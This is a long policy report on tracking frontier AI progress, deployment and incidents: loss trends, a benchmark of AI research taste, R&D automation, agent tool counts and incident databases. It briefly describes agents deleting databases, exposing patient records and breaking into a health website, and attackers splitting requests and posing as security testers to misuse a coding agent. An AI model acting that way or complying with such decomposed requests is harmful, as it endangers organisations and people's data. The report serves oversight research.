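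On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. He wants developers to adopt common limits, with each committing not to go past a given loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models has reached an agreed milestone.

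METR analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plotted loss against release date for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, that OpenAI had tested on the same held-out sample of its own code, and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token had been rising by about 2% a year and was now rising by 17%. At these rates, loss fell further in nine months of 2026 than in the previous three years.

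Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left one unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, so it did not cause the break. But the break does depend on a few models from 2026 and on release dates, which can be months after training. The three also discuss what further data would help interpret the break. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates. The points would stay close to the old trend if the new models were just much larger, but would fall below it if better methods were responsible.

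*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum user gw, argues that METR should have discussed a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The steep slope might then reflect OpenAI clearing a backlog of research, without needing help from automated AI researchers. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, not as definitely true. The explanation is testable, because loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

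Broader measures of capability did not jump in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while the Epoch index and METR's own index do not. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a type of note it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

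The measurement may also be at fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict. A model with a loss of 1.0 on four-character tokens has a loss of 0.25 per character, while one with a loss of 1.2 on five-character tokens has 0.24, so the second predicts text better despite its higher loss per token. OpenAI also admits that its held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI changed the tokeniser in 2024, so that change cannot easily explain a break in 2026.

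### Why loss alone would be a poor speed limit

GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but had nearly the same pretraining loss, according to Mowshowitz. Over most of that period, OpenAI's models went from tasks of about four minutes to tasks of more than two hours on METR's time-horizon measure. Anyone watching only the loss would have concluded that little was happening. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar example, in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and is not measured by the loss.

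In a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought a limit based on loss had drawbacks that other rules would have to make up for. Developers who had reached the limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, and might then move ahead in one large step when the limit rose.

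Comparing companies is harder still, because their tokenisers and training data differ. Mowshowitz suggests first tracking each developer's own models over time. A regulator could then notice a sudden break in one company's curve without knowing whether that company was ahead of another.

### TasteVal: how good is AI at AI research?

A falling loss is a result of research, but it shows little about whether people or AI systems are doing that research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly tested one part of the work, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, which they call experimental taste. They did not test the ability to choose problems worth solving.

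TasteVal has eight tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results, so the tested model gains little advantage from being good at programming. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same limits and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

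A model's compute multiplier is the chip time an expert needed to reach a certain result, divided by the chip time the model needed to match it. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4 had scored 0.03. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert.

The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Models have become much quicker at reaching a good answer, but the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. The faster trend matters to a developer that is short of chips for research, but it is not the rate at which AI research in general is improving.

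The tasks are also tidier than real research, because a model can check its score at any time. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts could see the rule when they did the tasks, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare with people under equal conditions.

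An AI reviewer checked 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the scientific literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, and forty hours on one chip may leave little room for invention. The models had a clearer weakness in accounting for chance variation. In the strongest human attempts, experts first measured how much results varied between repeated runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

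Forecasts are sensitive to these numbers. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the model's median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that a trend measured on a single chip holds for research on far larger clusters.

### The September paper on automating AI research

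GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* calls for developers to report how far they have automated their own research, and for governments to consider placing auditors inside the companies. Pachocki and Clark wrote it with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 18 others. Stan (2026) covered it in *The window for action may close* as a warning from senior scientists at the companies concerned.

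Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take days for its staff to complete. Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI research today. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel. The copies would help build better successors, which would add still more research capacity. The 22 authors think this feedback could cause an "intelligence explosion", compressing years of progress into months or less, even though each further discovery tends to take more work and some tasks resist automation.

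One objection is that a larger research workforce still has to share a limited number of chips. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (GovAI, 2026) models that case by holding both chips and human researchers constant. Acceleration then sustains itself only if AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough and also gets more research out of each unit of computing. Tadepalli estimated that the first condition probably holds and that the second is "on the knife-edge". An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. The paper's summary says this is more than everything else combined, which must mean everything else the model treats as a separate parameter. Better data on the efficiency of frontier models would therefore narrow the forecast more than any other measurement.

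Sceptics also doubt that AI has already caused a speed-up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain at Anthropic, but had no decisive evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, replied that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's later doubling might come from the same change in training methods, made a year later. If coding agents had produced a second speed-up across the industry, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but nostalgebraist sees only a doubling at each company.

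Company statistics can't settle this because they mostly measure activity. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In *Notes*, METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents speed up an individual researcher more than twofold. A twofold gain would be large but far from eightfold, and discoveries won't increase as fast as code if researchers are waiting for chips.

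### How much outsiders can see of internal deployment

Reports on automation would be useful even if the sceptics are right, because the disputed facts are mostly ones only the companies know: when they trained each model, how much computing power it took and which work AI did. OpenAI's loss chart gave outsiders a rare look at an unreleased model, and Mowshowitz noted a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra.

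California's SB 53 gives officials some limited information. It requires large frontier developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. However, developers make these assessments themselves, and the summaries do not have to show how much of their research is done by AI.

Outside evaluators get a closer look, on terms that the company agrees to. METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR was unpaid. It had ten business days of access to the model for its tests, which used five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in Anthropic's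 own policies.

An embedded auditor would stay in the company between releases, much as US bank supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks. The auditor could ask what Anthropic counts as "high-level supervision", compare the 26% with records of what the systems did, and repeat the check a month later using the same definition. The auditor would also see valuable trade secrets. A company that could end the arrangement at will might do so when the findings became awkward, so the auditor would need a legal right to stay and someone in government to report to.

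## Finding out where AI is deployed and how it is used

The same model, with the same score on a capability evaluation, can do very different amounts of harm depending on who uses it, for what, and with what permissions. Suppose a retailer has a model read 10,000 refund requests a day, and the model wrongly approves one in 1,000. If a clerk reviews its decisions and catches nine errors in ten, the retailer pays one wrongful refund a day. If the model can pay customers directly, the retailer pays all ten, and a fraudster who learns which wording gets false claims approved could take far more.

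Permissions matter most for agents. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent that can only analyse information may deceive its user but can't act itself. Agents with wider access have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Sometimes nobody has decided how much access an agent should have. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that the programs that connect an agent to files and other software can run with the permissions of whoever installed them. The same agent could therefore do more damage on a system administrator's laptop than on a receptionist's.

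A law that selects models by their training compute doesn't consider where or how they are used. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticize New York's RAISE Act for this and would judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. A regulator would need information about use to apply these criteria and to estimate exposure, which is needed to convert a count of incidents into a rate.

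### Who holds the information

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) divide the information governments could obtain after a model's release into three types, which different companies hold.

Integration and model usage information covers which applications build on a model, which industries use it, and how much they use it. The model host, the company that runs the model on its servers, usually has this information. Application usage information covers what people do with a product, such as screening CVs or asking for medical advice, and which tools the product gives the model. The application's developer has this information, and the host processes the same data, but the host's customers often expect it not to look. Impact and incident information covers the effects on people, and no company in the supply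 chain has all of it. A rejected job applicant may know about a harm the developer never hears about, so governments have to survey the people affected or track indicators such as employment.

One company can develop a model, host it and run the application built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. These roles can also be split between companies. Duolingo deals with the learners who use Duolingo Max, a language-learning product built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft has hosted Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, on its cloud, so an official who asked only Mistral how that model is used might get a very incomplete answer.

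Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to link the three types of information. In CV screening, for example, a host's records might show that most recruitment firms in a country rely on one model, and the firms' records might show how often it rejects applicants. A survey of applicants could then reveal whether the same people are being rejected everywhere, which the host's records alone would not show.

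### Official business surveys

The simplest way to find out whether businesses use AI is to ask them. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses, drawn from a sample of 1.2 million. It asks whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. About 20,000 reply (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). The bureau uses their answers to produce national estimates by industry and firm size.

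In late September and early October 2026, 24.6% of American businesses used AI, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Germany's statistical office reports a larger rise, from 26% to 37% in a year, in *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 points. The German figure leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, while about 57% of American firms have fewer than five, so these numbers don't show that American businesses are behind. Adoption also varies widely within Europe, from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark in 2025, according to Eurostat figures quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady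 improvement* (2025).

Other ways of counting give very different results for the United States. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights each firm by its number of employees. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records from the company Ramp instead of a survey. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) explains whom those records cover.

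| Share | When | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | December 2025 | US firms that use AI | Allen |
| 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | US firms that use AI, weighted by employment | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| 41% | November 2025 | US workers who use generative AI in their work | Allen |
| 78% | November 2025 | US workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | Allen |
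| 24.6% | September to October 2026 | US firms that use AI | Kent Applied |
| 55.9% | September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's sample that paid for AI that month | Benaich |

Allen attributes most of the gap between the surveys to whom they count. If a town had nine firms of ten people that didn't use AI and one firm of 910 people that did, only 10% of its firms would use AI, but 91% of its workers would be at a firm that did. Someone who wants to know how many businesses a new rule would affect needs the share of firms. The share of workers is closer to how many people could come across AI at work, though many of the 910 may never use it.

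Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and then it began asking about use in any business function. Manufacturers' reported use rose by 159%, or 7.5 percentage points, between the old series and the new one. On 19 October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again, to "Super Intelligence or SI", as Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The bureau explains on the new form that SI used to be called AI, but the new name may still account for part of any rise or fall in reported use after that date.

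Even a perfectly worded yes-or-no question can't measure how much a firm uses AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives, found that 69% of firms used AI but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. About a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI, and some employees use it without telling their managers. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,503 British businesses, is more detailed and covers topics including how often firms use AI and how far people oversee it. It could perhaps distinguish between the two retailers in the refund example, which the American question would count identically. But the survey has run only twice so far, about a year apart.

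### What developers learn from conversations

Developers can learn how people use their models by analysing what they type. Anthropic's system for this, Clio, takes a sample of conversations with Claude and uses a model to summarise each one, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model labels each group, and the system drops groups drawn from too few people. Analysts see the labels and the size of each group, such as the share of conversations about fixing code, without reading the conversations.

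Stein compares the results of several such studies. In November 2025, computing and mathematics made up 36% of conversations on Claude.ai, the public chat service, and 52% of use through Claude's API, which lets other companies' software call the model. Office and administrative work accounted for 8% on the chat service and 15% through the API, so a study of the chat service alone would have missed much of the office work that businesses use the model for.

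The differences between companies are larger still. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, programming took up 58% of tokens in 2025. Computing and mathematics made up 6.5% of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Some of this gap comes from method, since one study counted tokens and the other counted conversations, and Microsoft's method spreads a general activity over several occupations. But programmers also choose different products than people who want help with a search, and no single developer can observe the whole market. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, for instance, so its figures don't cover use there.

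A developer also can't see what a user does with an answer. A conversation about chemotherapy doses might come from a student or from a nurse about to give an injection. Because the system drops small groups to protect privacy, it is better at finding common uses than rare dangerous ones. A developer has to look for the dangerous ones separately, with tools that can trace a conversation back to an account.

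### Counting 177,000 agent tools

Researchers can also track agents through the tools they need, because many developers publish these tools. For the UK AI Security Institute, Stein tracked tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent one or more tools, for example to read a calendar, send an email or control a web browser.

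Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery, and found 73,338 candidate servers. After removing duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that were documentation or unrelated code, 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools remained. The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into three types: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model on the type 81% of the time. They agreed with the model on the field of work a tool supports 78% of the time, but often disagreed with each other about it.

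To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download figures from two public software libraries. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Software and IT accounted for 67% of the published tools and 90% of server downloads, so agents were still mostly doing technical work, at least among people who install tools this way.

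Most action tools supported work with medium stakes, such as administering computer systems. Finance was the exception, with more action tools for high-stakes occupations than the general pattern would predict. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, describes the study as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. Servers able to make payments grew 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, while public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold. The protocol was only two months old in January 2025, so some of the growth must come from developers adopting it rather than from more use of agents.

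The 65% action share is also better evidence of what agents can do than of what they did. Stein can't tell which tools an agent used after a download, so the study counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If someone installs a calendar server with four tools for reading entries and six for changing them, and only ever checks dates, the study still records six uses of action tools.

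Monitoring public servers may be most useful for early warning. A volunteer's server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chat service the following April, and OpenAI did so in August. A regulator watching the public servers would have had four to eight months' notice that agents were about to get access to ordinary people's calendars.

Public tools reveal little about private use. A bank that builds its own connection between an agent and its payment system won't publish it, and the most consequential tools may well be private ones like this. Download counts also leave out servers that run remotely, copies that companies keep internally, and the ready-made connectors inside commercial chatbots. An employer can search its computers for the settings files that agents leave behind, but the detector tested in *Detecting Shadow AI* reads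 only the files in the user's profile, so it misses tools that a programmer has set up for a single project.

Stein expects the method to become less useful for two reasons. A browser tool can book a train or download malware, so a count of browser tools becomes less informative as agents rely on them more. Agents may also start to write their own tools as needed, without publishing them. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, although people still published those servers.

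### Reports on malicious use

Developers also look for users who mean harm. They start from tips from security companies and automatic warnings about suspicious requests. They then link accounts that seem related, close them, and sometimes publish what they found. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A month later, Anthropic reported that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them.

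These reports contain details that surveys could not provide. In the case Anthropic reported, the attackers split their work into harmless-looking requests and told Claude they were testing a client's defences. A system that checked each request separately would probably have classed much of it as ordinary security work, so investigators had to look at the pattern across requests.

Counts of closed accounts are much less useful than descriptions of individual cases. If 1,000 accounts misuse a model each quarter, a developer that catches 20% of them closes 200. If it improves its detection to 40%, it closes 400, and the published figure doubles although misuse hasn't changed. A falling number is just as ambiguous, and Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop warn that compulsory reporting could encourage companies to detect less. Attackers can also learn from the published report how others were caught.

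### Why open-weight models leave no central record

Anthropic could investigate the espionage campaign because the attackers' requests ran through its own service. The developer of an open-weight model may receive no data about its use. If a cloud company hosts the model and sells access to it, or an application developer runs it on rented servers, some records exist, but they are scattered across many businesses. A company that only rents out the servers may know how much computing power its customer used but not what it was used for. When people run the model on their own machines, nobody else has a record of how they use it.

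Download counts don't fill the gap. One download may go to a hobbyist who never opens the file and another to a company with a million customers, and anyone can pass on a copy without downloading it again. Surveys cover firms that use open-weight models, but they don't reach criminals. Matias and Zhang cite a demonstration by researchers at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Because the models ran locally, no developer could have stopped the worm by closing an account. Matias and Zhang conclude that incident reporting has to cover the whole supply chain, including those who host and deploy a model. The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so some of the systems whose use is hard to track are quite capable.

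### Privacy, trade secrets and three replies

Developers and hosts have much of the data that governments lack, but they have serious reasons not to share it. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and expect this to stay private. Companies paste in contracts and unreleased code. Even totals can be sensitive, because if a host published its usage by industry, competitors would learn which markets were growing and which were still open. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue that making some of this information public could be good for competition, but that is unlikely to persuade a company that paid to find those customers.

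The usual way to protect privacy is aggregation, which means sharing totals instead of conversations. This removes most of the privacy risk, but not all of it. If a host reports 50 hospitals using agents in a region one month and 51 the next, and only one new hospital has opened there, people can tell that the new hospital uses agents. Statisticians can prevent this by changing each figure by a small random amount, so that 51 might appear as 49 or 53. US statistical agencies may no longer have that option. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department order bans such "noise infusion", and that Census Bureau leaders read the ban as covering data swapping and methods with formal mathematical guarantees of privacy. Aggregation also does little to protect trade secrets, because total usage by industry is what the host wants to hide.

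Minimum group sizes help protect privacy. For example, a host might publish a figure only if it covers at least 100 users. But if the total for a region is 1,000 and the published groups add up to 960, anyone can work out that the hidden group has 40, so the host has to hide a second group as well. A hundred users may also all work for one company, in which case the figure reveals that company's business, so the rule should set a minimum number of organisations too. As in developers' own studies, these limits also hide small groups that are dangerous, such as 30 people trying to culture a dangerous virus. Oversight therefore needs different rules from publication, because a security agency may need to be told in confidence about a group that is too small to include in a public table.

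Researcher access means letting approved outsiders work with more detailed data under supervision. They can ask questions that the company didn't think of or preferred not to ask, and can check whether its labels are right. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a route to data from the largest online platforms. Of the three replies, this one protects privacy least, because more people see more detail. A company that chooses the researchers can also exclude its critics. Researchers have sometimes collected conversations directly from users instead. WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, includes only those of people who agreed to share them. Consent largely answers the privacy objection, but people who know that strangers will read their conversations may leave out things they want to hide.

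Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop point to the UK's Office for National Statistics as an example of how to get figures that companies won't share. It receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets it compel businesses to answer its surveys. A similar power over model hosts would let a government collect usage data by industry without publishing each company's share. A voluntary arrangement would be easier to start, but the companies that shared the most information might not be the ones whose models most needed monitoring.

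## Collecting and counting AI incidents from public sources

Because no company has a full record of the harm its AI does, people who collect incidents mostly work from public information. The best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. Both are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often those things happen.

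### How a bus crash became incident 1825

On 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, a self-driving bus swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. No one was injured, and the city suspended the service. By mid-November, the front page of the AI Incident Database listed the city's notice as the source for incident 1825.

Such an entry begins when someone submits a source. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, most from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, though some also set up keyword alerts.

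Atherton and McGregor (2026) describe how editors assess submissions in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An editor checks that the source describes a specific event with harm or near harm, and asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A bus that steers itself into a wall easily qualifies as an incident, but a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme doesn't if ordinary access controls were at fault.

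The editor then searches the database for the same event, using names, places and distinctive phrases. Many duplicates cover later developments in an event already recorded, such as a lawsuit or an apology. If Japanese investigators publish their findings on the crash, an editor should add them to incident 1825 as another report instead of opening a new incident.

Next, the editor records who built the system, who used it and who suffered the harm, and adds broad tags so that researchers can find groups of incidents, such as all those involving automated driving. The editor enters the date of the event, if known, even if the article came out years later. Finally, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. Editors record allegations without judging whether they are true, so most titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". The Toyooka title contains neither word, which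 the guide allows when an institution involved has confirmed the event.

### The same job done by language models

The OECD monitor automates nearly all of this. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure in use since November 2024. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (which involve actual harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The models also classify each article separately, and the monitor uses the most common answer. To find duplicates, the software retrieves the ten existing summaries closest in meaning to the new one, and a model judges whether the new one belongs with any of them.

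OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* can add articles to an event for only four days, so it is likely to treat later ones as separate events. For instance, after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health website in June 2026, the monitor listed an incident dated 10 November, when the news was that Australia would set up an AI regulator. The software can also merge separate events. One entry for 1 December combines a British test, in which GPT-6 models broke into a simulated network, with a real breach of Canadian government networks that also has its own entry. Some of the hazards listed for the same day are remote, such as a forecast of a worldwide collapse in asset prices and a plan to put an AI data centre in orbit.

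### Four collections compared

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent project. Researchers also use its entries in their own work. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), for example, derives a classification of privacy and ethical incidents from them. A tracker at MIT, described in *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), uses language models to label the AI Incident Database's entries and doesn't collect incidents itself.

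| Collection | What it counts | Where entries come from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Submissions, mostly news articles; human editors decide | Incident numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents (actual harm) and hazards (plausible harm) | News articles; language models decide | About 19,533 on 2 December 2026 |
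| AIAAIC | Public events that cause or could cause harm, and controversies | Public material, including submissions | No current total |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's incidents, with added labels | The AI Incident Database | No entries of its own |

The OECD's total is more than ten times the AI Incident Database's and grew by about 30 entries a day in November, but that doesn't mean it is ten times as complete. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two in the spring, over a third of the OECD's entries were hazards rather than incidents. They also searched both for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches, six of which were individual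 cases. MIT's tracker uses the AI Incident Database's data, so a trend that appears in both has not been independently confirmed.

The labels come from taxonomies, which are sets of categories for sorting incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taxonomies of causes from taxonomies of harms. In incident 1558, for example, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed a bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors. A taxonomy of causes would classify this incident by what the system was for, what technique it used and how it failed, while a taxonomy of harms would classify it by whether anybody lost money or had their rights violated. Sidhu and colleagues see no need to choose between the two, since they are used to answer different questions.

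Even people find it hard to apply a taxonomy consistently. In MIT's pilot, two expert reviewers independently labelled ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers later settled on a shared set of labels. On the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, four of the eight language models tested agreed with those labels less than would be expected by chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the agreement between the two reviewers on all five taxonomies. But the team had improved the instructions using the same ten incidents, and the reviewers' own agreement on severity was low. With severity labels this inconsistent, a small rise in average severity on the tracker could easily be noise.

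### Why a count is not a risk

Even a collection with no duplicates and perfect labels would count reports, and the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × incident rate × chance of being reported

Consider an invented chatbot in two successive years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million |
| Incidents per million users | 2 | 1 |
| Incidents | 200 | 300 |
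| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 20 | 60 |

Suppose the number of users grows from 100 million to 300 million while the risk to each user halves and the chance that an incident is reported doubles. The number of incidents rises by half, which matters to anyone who has to treat or compensate the victims, but the number of reports triples, for example from 20 to 60. Dividing reports by users doesn't fully correct for this, because the rate is 0.2 per million both times and the risk looks unchanged. Only someone who knew that the chance of being reported had doubled could tell that the risk had halved.

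The chance that an incident reaches a database is the product of several others. As Mengesha and colleagues describe it, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and get it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If 70% of incidents got through each of these six stages, only 12% would reach the database. A fatal robotaxi crash in California will probably get through all of them. The harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may go unnoticed, since each victim sees only a rejected application.

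Editors also affect the chance that an incident is recorded. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. The titles of at least 13 mention Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed faked videos around an election there and worked back through the local press. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a sign of how often harm occurs. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 108 new incidents from November to January. The 37% rise could come from more harm, more use of AI or more hours of editing.

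### Correcting for delay, use and attention

Health agencies have long had to work with late and incomplete counts of disease. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) adapts these agencies' methods to AI incidents. Co-author Sean McGregor also co-wrote the AI Incident Database's editorial guide.

They begin with delay. Recent months always look too quiet, because many of their incidents have not yet reached the database. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that even the figures for past years keep changing. Nowcasting estimates the missing incidents from how long earlier ones took to arrive:

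estimated incidents = incidents recorded so far / share normally recorded by now

If half of all incidents are normally added to the database within three months, and it has 8 for a month that ended three months ago, the nowcast estimates a total of 16. For a very recent month, when normally only 5% of incidents have been added, each extra report raises the estimate by 20. Nowcasts are therefore least reliable for the most recent months, which people most want to know about. They also assume that delays follow a stable pattern, which an editor can disrupt by researching five years of old cases.

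The next correction is for exposure. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues used the miles that companies reported driving autonomously in California. No equivalent figure exists for deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people, so they used the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that GitHub users had given eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every two years. Stars show interest in a tool, but a criminal could make a thousand deepfakes without starring any of the tools.

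The last correction is for media attention. For deepfakes, a regression estimates how many incidents to expect in a month given the exposure and the number of Google searches for "deepfake", and the analysis continues with the part of the count that the regression doesn't explain. But a real wave of harm also makes people search, so the correction may remove some of the real increase in incidents. In this case, the link between searches and incidents was not statistically significant. The analysis makes no such correction for cars, on the grounds that bursts of coverage after a fatal crash are too short to need one.

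News data is more reliable when the question is about news coverage itself. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining, which does not require an exposure figure.

### Six phases, and a test on self-driving cars

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments that lacked exact case numbers still had to act, and many relied on broad phases of the outbreak. Abraham and colleagues propose six for each type of AI incident:

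| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No known incidents, though some may have gone undetected |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, at a very low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
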